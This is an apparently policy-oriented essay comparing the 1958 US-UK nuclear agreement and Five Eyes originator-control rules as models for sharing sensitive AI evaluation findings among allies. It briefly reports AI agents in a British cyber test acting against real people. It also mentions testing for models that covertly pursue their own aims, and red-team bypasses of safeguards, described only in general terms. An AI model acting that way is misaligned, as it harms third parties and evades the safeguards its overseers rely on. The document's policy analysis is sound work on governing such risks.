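# Allied intelligence-sharing agreements as models for exchanging sensitive AI evaluation findings

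## Which AI test results governments might keep secret

Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Some of what the testers learn could help an attacker, and they withhold part of it. Allied states already have ways to share dangerous information with one another while keeping it from everyone else. The United States and Britain exchange nuclear weapon secrets under a 1958 agreement, and both exchange intelligence with Australia, Canada and New Zealand as part of the "Five Eyes". Whether either arrangement would suit AI depends first on what a test result contains, because some parts are far more dangerous than others, and some are far easier for outsiders to discover.

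### AI evaluations and the people who run them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, the model answers a fixed set of questions and a computer grades the answers. An agentic evaluation gives the model tools and a long task to finish. In safeguard testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make a model do things its developer trained it to refuse. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only internet search. These categories come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Methods are still changing. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft guide to uplift testing for public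 comment only in November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

A model seldom shows everything it can do at the first request, so testers rewrite their prompts, supply tools and sometimes train the model further to bring out its full abilities. Without this work, called elicitation, an evaluator may underestimate a model that has an ability but does not display it under default settings, according to the Network's guide. Realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI, the British government's testing institute, gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to mirror an attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

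Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test their own models and also bring in outside specialists. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can carry out; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims; and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model.

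The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It has no legal power to demand a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and point out that its access to models depends on the developers' goodwill.

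The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page records Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page shows ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). The official acronym is now CAISSI, but most of the literature, including the papers on its work with Britain, uses the shorter CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI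 safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The story also reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research; Congress began asking why in August.

### The six parts of a finding

An evaluation finding is what a test shows about a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, together with the supporting methods and outputs. It has six parts: the fact that the model has some ability, the score, the test questions, the elicitation method, the harmful output, and any way to bypass the model's safeguards. People who disagree about whether "the results" should be secret often have different parts in mind.

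In an invented case, a developer lends AISI an unreleased model called Heron. AISI's testers build forty simulated water-treatment plants that run the software of real industrial controllers, and Heron takes over some of them with no human help. Heron therefore has a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that could help someone cause serious harm.

The most basic part of the finding is that Heron can do this at all. An attacker who learns this knows where to spend effort, and Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could steer malicious actors or rival states towards lines of work they would not have thought promising. But water companies and ministers cannot prepare for a threat they have never heard of. More people have a good reason to know this part than any of the other five, and governments do publish such facts. In spring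 2026, for example, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

Heron succeeded on 14 of 40 plants. With so few attempts, its true success rate on similar plants could plausibly be between about 22% and 50%, and an official deciding whether the model is safe to release needs that range as well as the score. A water company needs only the rough size of the threat. An attacker would gain modestly from the score, which helps in choosing between models. Heron's commercial rivals may benefit most from an early leak. That is one reason Thurnherr advises the British and American institutes against sharing results on unreleased models with the whole Network by default.

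The test questions are the forty simulated plants and the answer key. If they leak into the training data of Heron's successor, the successor may pass because it has seen the answers, and AISI will no longer be able to rely on the test. Evaluators call this contamination. In biology the danger is more direct, since a question set may have to include correct answers about how to make a weapon. AISI has kept such material private from early on. In 2024 it tested models on more than 600 unpublished biology and chemistry questions that experts had written for it, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says that it more broadly keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. That includes developers, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for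 effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing don't protect the evaluator's secrets as well as they should. Defenders lose little from this secrecy. A second institute needs the questions to repeat the test exactly, but it can often judge the test's quality from an account of how the testers built and checked the questions, plus a few made-up samples.

It is harder to decide whether to keep the elicitation method secret. Under default settings Heron took over 2 plants; it reached 14 only after the testers had built it a set of tools and a way of dividing up the task. An attacker who obtains the method gets that whole improvement without having to do the same work. The water companies have no use for the method, but an allied institute that lacks it may rerun the test, find that Heron takes over only 2 plants, and conclude that the British are exaggerating.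 The Network's members agree that an evaluator should report enough for others to replicate the result, but AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* acknowledges that openness about methods can conflict with limiting the replication of "concerning capabilities", and lists what to share as an unsettled question.

The harmful output is the attack code that Heron wrote. Anyone who has it can use it without access to Heron. The controllers' manufacturer needs the code, or at least a description of the flaw it exploits, to write a repair, and the water companies need that repair. Once they have installed it, the code loses most of its usefulness to an attacker and secrecy matters much less. If Heron had instead produced workable instructions for a pathogen, no manufacturer could issue a fix, and hardly anyone beyond the specialists who check the text for accuracy would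 have a reason to read it.

The last part of the findings is the method for bypassing the safeguards. The developer has trained Heron to refuse to help attack infrastructure, but the testers have found a wording that gets around the refusal. This may be the most useful part to an attacker once Heron is on sale, since the same method may unlock other forbidden tasks. The developer needs the full details immediately. Other developers may want them too, because such methods sometimes work on more than one model. Everyone else needs to know only that the safeguard is weak.

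The fullest official advice is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote in 2026 for the website of ISED, the innovation ministry. Its default is maximum transparency, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious actors, and test sets at risk of contamination. It divides recipients into the public, trusted actors such as governments, and developers. The institute would let evaluators send details of safeguard bypasses securely to the Network's government members. Thurnherr is warier of sharing so widely, and suggests that Britain and the United States consider exchanging the most sensitive material one-to-one with particular allies. Thurnherr's scheme is tentative and uses broad categories, such as "detailed evaluation methods", that cover several of the six parts. But the worry behind it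 is sound, because each additional recipient could leak a finding.

### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

The Canadian advice is to share sensitive details with trusted actors "under appropriate controls", but it does not specify them. Governments have a standard set of controls, which they developed for military and diplomatic secrets.

Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret. It limits who may see the information and exposes those who disclose it to punishment. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that a state protects information that gives it a significant edge over adversaries, or that would give them an edge capable of doing it significant damage. The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints. An official judges how much harm disclosure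 would do and marks the document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The information must also concern a listed subject. The list in a handbook for Pentagon classifiers, DoD (1999), includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an American finding about a model like Heron would easily fit there. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so CAISI's results could qualify, while a developer's tests of its own product, on their own, would not. Britain's levels are Official, which covers routine government business, Secret and Top Secret. The Network's guide to automated evaluation carries the word "Official" on every page.

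A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may handle classified information up to a given level. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign connections and criminal record, among other things, and the process can take months. Clearances are an awkward fit for AI findings. The engineers who could close the hole in Heron's safeguards and those who could repair the water controllers work for two different private companies. If a government had marked the details Secret, it ordinarily could not show them to any of these engineers until they held clearances.

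Under the need-to-know principle, a cleared person may also see a secret only if their work requires it, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Hurel and colleagues include need-to-know among the established security principles they would apply to outside testing of AI models. It suits a finding in six parts fairly well, because a government could give the water regulator the fact and the score, the controllers' manufacturer the flaw, and an allied testing team the elicitation method, without giving any of them the rest.

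### Secrets that someone made up and facts that others can find

All these controls restrict people who have received the information. They don't stop someone else from working it out independently, and how much that matters depends on the kind of secret.

Some secrets are made up, like a password, while others are discoverable facts, like the strength of a metal. The physicist Louis Ridenour drew much the same distinction in 1945, between "operational" and "scientific" information, when governments were deciding what to do about the secrets of the atomic bomb. Others can learn a password only by theft or guessing, and its owner can change it if it leaks. Any competent laboratory with a sample can measure a metal's strength. A state can keep such a fact secret for a time, but it cannot change the fact after a leak or stop a rival from running the experiment.

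AISI's forty simulated plants are like the password, because the testers invented them and can invent forty more. Heron's ability to attack such plants is like the strength of the metal, because others can discover it independently. Heron's exact score depends on AISI's private test, but outsiders could reach the same broad conclusion with a different test. Another model or a patient person might also find the flaw in the controllers without using Heron. Elicitation falls between the two categories, because the testers invented their tools but a second team may build different ones that work as well. Others could also find the safeguard bypass, but the developer can remove it.

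Whether a result can be kept secret then depends on who has access to the product. Before release, only the developer and those it lets in do. After release, any customer does, and if Heron is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so does anyone with the computers to run it. Secrecy law makes some allowance for this, since the Pentagon handbook bars officials from classifying information that is already in the public domain.

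A group of allies would need to know whether its members can exchange such findings in confidence and how long the findings would stay secret. The members already say they want to share. AISI lists sharing findings with allies as part of its mission, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety in 2024, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises a stronger focus on sharing information about the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models. It is harder to establish whether a member that receives Heron's bypass would be bound to protect it, and by what. Outsiders could also learn of a finding through a leak or discover it independently. If that happens within a few weeks for most findings, even an agreement without loopholes would protect very little.

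## The 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement on nuclear weapons

The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement probably contains the firmest promises that allies have made about dangerous technical knowledge. Under this treaty, the United States and Britain exchange information about nuclear weapons, including warhead design. The historian John Baylis has called it "one of the most remarkable agreements ever reached between two sovereign states". It was hard to get because American law had kept such secrets from Britain for most of the previous twelve years, even though British scientists had helped to build the first atomic bomb.

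### How the sharing stopped and started again

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined Britain's bomb project, codenamed Tube Alloys, to the American one. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* barred either country from passing information about the project to third parties without the other's consent. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson, a State Department adviser, later wrote that scientists working on the same research problem were to exchange information fully, while information about building and running large plants needed a separate arrangement each time, approved by a joint committee. In 1944 the two leaders added that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it.

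Nuclear cooperation between the US and Britain hardly outlasted the war. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for information to help Britain build its own plants, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade officials to pass nuclear secrets to other countries, including allies. The arrest of the British physicist Alan Nunn May for espionage during the debate over the bill had strengthened the case for a strict law.

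Britain did have uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under a temporary arrangement the two countries split new ore equally, and Arneson records that Britain's half was piling up unused while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the United States got a larger share of the ore, and the governments agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. With the 1946 Act in force, that was less than Britain had hoped for.

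In 1949 Britain and the United States discussed a bigger bargain, in which Britain would limit its bomb programme and receive American bombs. Several influential Americans already opposed it when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, as a member of the British team, and had given its secrets to the Soviet Union. The proposal failed after his arrest. In 1951 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had sat on the joint atomic committee, defected to Moscow, and American confidence in British security fell further.

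Britain continued its weapons programme alone, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and, after some failures, a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. A month before the hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and shaken the American belief that the United States was safely ahead. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, urged President Eisenhower to pool the two countries' efforts. Eisenhower had long thought the 1946 Act a mistake. Congress had loosened it in 1954 but still barred the sharing of important information on the design of a weapon's nuclear components. Congress removed that bar on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed their agreement the next day.

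### What American law permits

Nuclear weapon information, legally called Restricted Data, is secret by statute from the moment it exists, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, so on its face it covers a private physicist's notebook as well as a report from Los Alamos.

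Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act prohibits American officials from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 authorises. Section 144 contains several permissions, some broader than others. One allows the Defense Department to give an ally the data it needs to make defence plans, train its forces, assess what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons, and fit weapons to compatible delivery systems.

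Permission to exchange information on the weapons themselves is much harder to qualify for. The information must be necessary to improve the other nation's ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons, and that nation must already have made "substantial progress" in developing them. It must also be contributing materially to mutual defence under an international arrangement, which Britain does through NATO. The president must also determine that the exchange will promote American security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it.

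The substantial-progress condition reserves help for the countries that need it least, but sharing with a country that already has the bomb does less to spread nuclear weapons, because less of the information is new to it. Such a country also has information to share in return. In 1958 Britain was the only American ally that plainly qualified, as France did not test a bomb until 1960.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs how such an agreement is made. The partner must guarantee that it will not let Restricted Data reach unauthorised persons, or leave its jurisdiction, without American consent. The president approves the text and makes the security determination in writing. The agreement then goes to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses, and Congress has sixty days of continuous session to block it by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. Once the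 agreement is in force, officials can exchange individual documents without going back to Congress.

### What the two governments promised

The original treaty is in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959). Its preamble states that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", which repeats the statutory test almost word for word. Article II provides for two kinds of exchange. Under the first, the governments share whatever information they jointly judge necessary for defence planning, training, assessing potential enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. Under the second, they share other information about atomic weapons when the government holding it decides, after consulting its partner, that the partner needs it to improve its weapons.

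The treaty devotes a surprising amount of its text to security. Under Article VI, each government must give the other's material full protection and keep its security standards at least as high as when the treaty took effect. The sender can also specify which categories of people may see a document and how widely it may be shared. Article VIII commits the two governments to agreed classification policies, so that neither publishes what the other keeps classified. Under Article V, the recipient may use the information only for defence plans in the countries' mutual interest, unless they agree on a civil use.

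Article VII bars each government from passing the other's information to any other nation or international organisation unless the government that supplied it authorises the transfer or has told the other that it has already given that nation the same information. Intelligence agencies follow a similar practice, known as the third-party rule, but the restriction in Article VII is a treaty obligation.

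Even so, no court enforces these promises. The governments settle disagreements only by consultation, a practice they wrote into the text in 2024. British secrecy law deters officials from leaking American warhead designs, and the British government is careful with the designs because it knows the United States could stop sending them.

Most of the technical exchange takes place between Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in the United States and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) in Britain, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The mutual defense agreement*. Their specialists meet in joint working groups, which a defence minister called the "focal points for technical exchanges" in *Mutual defence agreement*, published in Hansard, the British parliamentary record. Each group covers a subject, such as warhead physics, nuclear materials, warhead electrical components or counter-terrorism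 technology. The groups give secret information to specialists who can check it, which matters because under Article IV the sender does not vouch for its accuracy or completeness.

### How easily the United States could stop

In September 1987 British officials prepared a memo for the defence secretary on what the United States was obliged to provide and how easily it could withdraw that help. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* quotes the memo's conclusion that continued exchange was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". The United States had already withdrawn its support "from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had halted nuclear testing.

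The treaty was in force throughout those years, and the United States did not have to break it. Under Article I, each government shares only if it determines that doing so will promote its own security without unreasonable risk. Under Article II, the sender decides whether the recipient needs weapon information. An American government that loses interest can therefore comply with the treaty while sending very little.

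Either government can also formally end the exchange of information under Article XII, which allows it to terminate Article II on one year's notice, at the end of the first ten years or of any five-year term after that. If the terms run from the treaty's entry into force in August 1958, the next opportunity to do this is in August 2028. *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (Kuramitsu, 2024) confirms that the latest amendment left this right in place.

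*The Shifting Dynamics* goes further than the memo and argues that cooperation now depends more on politics than on technical merit. That may be right about the decision to make the treaty permanent. It fits the 1960s less well, when the alliance was intact but Britain's testing had changed. Anyone copying the agreement for AI should expect that a partner can lose access either because political relations worsen or because it no longer has much to contribute.

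### The 2024 amendment

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* reports that the governments signed their latest amendment on 25 July 2024 and that it entered into force on 14 November. The main change was to delete the words "prior to December 31, 2024" from Article III bis, which covers transfers of materials and equipment, such as enriched uranium and non-nuclear weapon parts. The exchange of information never had an expiry date, only a periodic right to leave, so the frequent news reports that the amendment made the whole treaty permanent were slightly misleading.

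The changes to information sharing matter more for AI. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), Article II now covers "Atomic Information", meaning the American categories Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, and whatever Britain marks ATOMIC. It also covers related information: classified material, unclassified material that officials must still control by law, export-controlled technical data, and sensitive nuclear technology. In his letter to Congress, published as the White House's *Amendment to the Agreement between the United States of America* (2024), President Biden presents these changes as clarifications.

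Under a new sentence in Article II, the purposes of the exchange include the security of the "nuclear security enterprise" (the weapons laboratories, factories and their staff) and support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities". The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes threat reduction as keeping nuclear materials from non-state groups and countering terrorism that uses weapons of mass destruction. The governments had cooperated on this for years, and a working group on nuclear counter-terrorism technology existed in the 1990s.

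The amendment also settles some practical points that an AI agreement would have to address. Britain marks its more sensitive routine business Official-Sensitive, which is below the lowest US classification level, so the United States agreed to protect this material under separate written procedures. A British report on an AI model could easily carry the same marking. Anyone who wants to publish work derived from the exchange must first submit it to both governments for review. Nuclear weapon scientists take this for granted, but AI researchers would find it painful. If the treaty ends, each side must still protect what it has already received.

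Parliament also lost a recurring chance to examine the treaty, which used to come back to it whenever the governments extended the expiring provisions, most recently every ten years. At a House of Lords hearing recorded in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence first called many of the changes "housekeeping" but, when pressed, withdrew the word for this one. Kuramitsu reports that seven members of the House of Commons objected on other grounds, arguing that extending the treaty broke both countries' duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* replies that neither weapons nor control over them change hands.

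### Whether AI findings meet the same conditions

The agreement's history suggests that it has lasted 68 years because the governments had clear legal authority to share, each side had proved its ability, few people needed the secrets, the states owned what they were protecting, and the subject changed slowly. AI evaluation findings meet some of these conditions better than others.

Legal authority is the easiest to create, at least on paper. No American statute makes AI findings secret from the moment they are produced or sets out when officials may share them with an ally, and the ordinary classification rules do not always cover a developer's own tests. Congress could fill these gaps, but a new secrecy law could also block sharing with allies. The 1946 Act cut Britain off from American nuclear information, and Congress took twelve years to permit sharing that included warhead design. A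 secrecy law for AI would need an exception for allies from the start.

Britain's case looks strongest on proven ability. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the treaty is "premised upon the UK's status as an independent nuclear power", and that separate scientific communities in the two countries bring fresh perspectives to the same problems. AISI could make a similar case from its record of testing and its larger budget than CAISI's. Pitt-Rashid conceded that Britain has been the net beneficiary of the nuclear exchange, but the United States might well gain more from an exchange on AI testing. A new agreement could require "substantial progress" in testing models, which Britain would satisfy. Britain would have a much weaker claim if the agreement required progress in building them, since the strongest public models come from American companies. If those companies stopped giving AISI access,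 it would have less each year that its partner wanted to know, as happened to Britain's weapon scientists in the 1960s.

It is hard to judge whether more people would need to know an AI secret than a warhead design. AISI is tiny compared with AWE, which employs about 7,000 people at its main base, so the group of government testers handling an AI secret could be quite small. But a finding about Heron, the hypothetical model that attacks water plants, has to reach several private companies before it does any good, while a warhead design is useful to hardly anyone except the people who make warheads. Even a small group can leak, since Fuchs showed that one well-placed person is enough.

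The American and British governments own their warheads and the laboratories that study them, whereas Heron belongs to a company. That company may have discovered the same ability in its own tests, and it has customers, investors and perhaps a publication schedule. AISI could promise Washington that it would protect a finding, but it could not promise that the company would. Restricted Data is a partial exception, since the legal definition covers private work too. Even there, government control of plutonium and enriched uranium has provided much of the protection, because a thief with a stolen warhead design still needs those materials to make a bomb. A stolen method for getting round Heron's safeguards requires no such materials and could be used the same day.

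The agreement's worst fit with AI evaluation may be the pace at which its subjects change. In July 2003 a minister gave Parliament a list of the subjects on which working groups had exchanged information since 1973 (Hansard, 2003). A second answer, in November, listed the subjects pursued since 1997 (Hansard, 2003). Ten of the first thirteen subjects on the July list also appear on the November list, including warhead physics, nuclear materials and computational technology. Because the July list also runs up to 2003, the comparison cannot show how many subjects were new, but it does show that few of the older ones had lapsed. Two laboratories can build trust over decades when the questions stay the same. AISI tested 30 models in three years, and a finding about one of them may have little value by the time its successor is on sale.

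A treaty is still an option. The rules about marking, onward transfer and publication need not change with every model, and once they were in place, specialists could exchange individual findings quickly. But a treaty that listed particular dangers, as section 144 lists purposes, would become outdated.

### An AI finding that the treaty might already cover

If AISI or CAISI tested Heron for nuclear knowledge and, after much prompting, it produced a plausible design for the core of a weapon, the UK and US could perhaps share the finding under the 1958 agreement as it stands.

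In American law, "all" information concerning the design of atomic weapons is Restricted Data, with no exception for designs produced by software. Heron's answer would fall outside this category if it only repeated facts the government had declassified, but it might fall inside if it combined public facts into a working design. Only someone who already knows the classified information could tell. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so it would have to take the output to the Energy Department's weapons experts. In Britain, AWE's scientists would probably make the equivalent judgement, since the treaty's definition of Atomic Information depends on what Britain has marked ATOMIC.

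A finding that a commercial model could help terrorists design a weapon fits the first kind of exchange in Article II better than the second. It bears on what potential enemies could do, and it falls naturally under "nuclear threat reduction". The second kind, for improving the recipient's weapons, does not fit because Britain has no use for Heron's bomb design. American law is a little narrower than the treaty. Section 144 mentions the capabilities of potential enemies, but its permissions for military cooperation do not mention threat reduction. The two governments recorded their understanding that the listed purposes already include threat reduction, and Biden certified to Congress that the amendment met all statutory requirements. A lawyer could dispute that reading, but Congress let the amendment take effect.

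CAISI's place in the Commerce Department need not be an obstacle either. Under the last part of section 144, the president may authorise any American agency to share Restricted Data that officials have determined can be shared under such an agreement.

The other parts of the finding could be sent with the design if the governments agreed that they were related to it and necessary. The score and the nuclear test questions would surely qualify. The elicitation method and the safeguard bypass are less certain, because neither has to contain any physics. If the bypass also got Heron to discuss pathogens or computer intrusion, officials would be sending a general-purpose tool through a nuclear channel and would have to interpret "related" very broadly to justify it.

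The main difficulty is that the recipient may use a finding only for defence plans and may show it only to authorised people. Helping a company repair a chatbot would not easily count as a defence plan. The developer's engineers would need security investigations before they could see any Restricted Data, even data that came from their own model. Britain would also need American authorisation to tell Canada or Japan what it had received from Washington. Because these limits bind the recipient, AISI would have more freedom with its own findings, but its American partner would face the same limits on the British material.

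Suppose Heron produces instructions for a dangerous virus instead. The president's power under section 144 concerns Restricted Data, and a virus is not an atomic weapon. Article II does not help, because everything it covers must be Atomic Information or related to it. The treaty refers to *nuclear* threat reduction. The broader phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which normally includes biological weapons, comes from an Energy Department fact sheet.

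A cyber finding would normally fail to qualify for the same reason, but the 2024 wording creates one exception. If Heron could take over machinery at Los Alamos or AWE, the finding would concern the security of the nuclear security enterprise, and the governments could probably exchange it. If the same brand of controller ran both a weapons factory and a municipal waterworks, officials could send the finding under the treaty, but the recipient could use it only to protect the factory, not the waterworks, unless the governments agreed otherwise.

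Article V leaves the two governments free to exchange classified information through their other arrangements. Most biological and cyber findings would have to be shared through one of these, and the obvious candidate is their existing intelligence channel.

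## Five Eyes intelligence sharing and the originator's control over what is passed on

The Five Eyes agencies exchange far more material than the nuclear laboratories do, under commitments that are easier to withdraw from. Britain and the United States signed their agreement on signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of other countries' communications, on 5 March 1946. Congress stopped the exchange of nuclear secrets later that year, but the signals agreement survived, and the two governments kept its text secret until 2010. In a 2014 judgment on British surveillance, Mr Justice Burton described it as still governing the exchange of such intelligence. The British government told his tribunal that information from foreign governments made up "a significant proportion" of what its agencies held on terrorists, organised criminals and similar threats.

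### Sharing by default

NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft that both sides approved four months before signing, sets out the basic terms. (The National Security Agency, or NSA, is the American signals intelligence agency.) The governments promise to exchange the products of six kinds of work: collecting messages, acquiring documents and equipment, studying the pattern of traffic, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and learning how foreign communications systems work. Neither has to request particular items, because they exchange everything unless one government asks to leave something out and the other agrees. Under the nuclear treaty, by contrast, each government decides what its partner needs.

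The rule for methods is looser. Either government may withhold a technique when its "special interests" require it, but it must notify its partner and describe the technique well enough, in its own judgment, to convey why it matters. Both governments say they intend to keep such exceptions to a minimum.

The 1946 terms would suit AI findings rather well. Under them, AISI would send Heron's score and attack code to Washington by default. It could withhold the elicitation method if it told CAISI that the method existed and had raised the score from 2 water plants to 14. An American team that reran the test and got 2 would then know why. The weakness is that a government can also withhold something without saying so, and its partner may never find out.

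The agreement itself would not cover most findings about Heron. It deals only with communications intelligence and "collateral material", meaning other information that helps an agency intercept or decode messages. If Heron were good at breaking foreign ciphers, the signals agencies could perhaps exchange that finding as collateral material. A finding about water treatment plants or viruses would need another legal basis.

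Another clause bars each government from giving the intelligence to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless its partner consents. The accompanying security rules, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), are stricter and forbid giving it even to an office from which it might reach a person seeking commercial gain. Intelligence agencies had good reason to avoid becoming a research service for favoured companies. But if AI testers copied the clause, it would make it harder to give findings about Heron to its developer, which has a commercial interest in repairing Heron and is the only one that can.

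### The third-party rule

Under the 1945 draft, neither government could reveal even the agreement's existence to a third party. A government that wanted to deal with a third party on communications intelligence had to get its partner's consent first and share the results afterwards. These terms are an early form of the third-party rule, which lawyers also call originator control. The rule bars a state from passing on an ally's intelligence without that ally's consent.

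The General Security Agreement of 1961 contains a broader version, covering information that either government has classified and sent to the other through official channels. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the text through a lawsuit and published extracts in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The recipient promises not to release the information to a third government without the sender's approval, to protect it about as well as the sender does, to use it only for the purpose given, and to respect private rights such as trade secrets. The two governments seem to have amended the agreement in the 1980s, so the current wording may differ.

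The limit on what shared information may be used for may constrain AI testers as much as the ban on passing it on. If CAISI sent AISI a classified finding so that Britain could protect its water supply, AISI would need permission before using it to design a test for another company's model. The promise about trade secrets also matters, because a finding about Heron can reveal much about how its developer built it.

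Under an annex on companies, classified material normally goes from one government to the other, and each government passes it to its own cleared contractors. Britain may, however, send such material straight to an American-owned firm in Britain if the firm holds a suitable clearance and British disclosure policy allows it. AISI could perhaps use this exception to send classified material directly to the London office of an American AI developer. The annex excludes firms controlled by a third country from classified contracts, although the government releasing the information can make exceptions. If a German company made the controllers that Heron attacked, its engineers might have to wait for such an exception.

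Governments have sometimes treated their own oversight bodies as third parties, so that a parliamentary committee needs a foreign agency's consent to read what that agency sent. Privacy International objects that this cripples independent oversight and that foreign agencies are unlikely to consent. The objection also applies to AI findings. If a minister received a warning about Heron and did nothing, Parliament would struggle to find out.

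### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

In the 1945 draft, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were neither parties nor third parties. The United States could make arrangements with Canada after hearing Britain's views, but it had to deal with Australia and New Zealand through Britain or with Britain's approval. The agreement grew to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

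NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file that also contains a redraft from October 1956, sets out the conditions of entry. Each country gave formal assurances that it would follow the agreement's rules on third parties, security and commercial use. Each also had to accept a common set of handling regulations without reservation, and Britain made its continued cooperation conditional on compliance with those regulations.

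Members had unequal access. Washington and London agreed not to pass each other's intelligence reports to the three newcomers without consent. They would send technical material only if it was relevant to a newcomer's own tasks, and the agency that produced it could add restrictions. The newcomers gained more through joint work. The Australian signals centre in Melbourne, for example, had British, Australian and New Zealand staff and exchanged material directly with the NSA.

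An AI group could grow in the same way. France or Japan might first accept the handling rules, then receive findings in areas its own institute tests, and later get wider access. But the founders would decide what is relevant to a newcomer, and they may not know which products its water companies use.

### Markings, liaison officers and security rules

American agencies mark documents with limits on sharing. The most restrictive common marking is NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals"). ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence, applies it to information that no foreign government or organisation may receive in any form without the originating agency's prior consent. REL TO lists the countries that may see a document, so "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to Britain but no other foreign country. ORCON ("originator controlled") means that a recipient must ask the originator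 before sharing the information further, even within its own government.

Agencies mark individual paragraphs as well as whole documents. A report on Heron could therefore release the basic warning to all five countries and the score to Britain, while marking the safeguard bypass NOFORN. Under ODNI's policy directive *ICD 403*, agencies should use as few restrictive markings as they can and write reports at a level suitable for release abroad. But an official who fears blame for a leak still has a reason to restrict too much.

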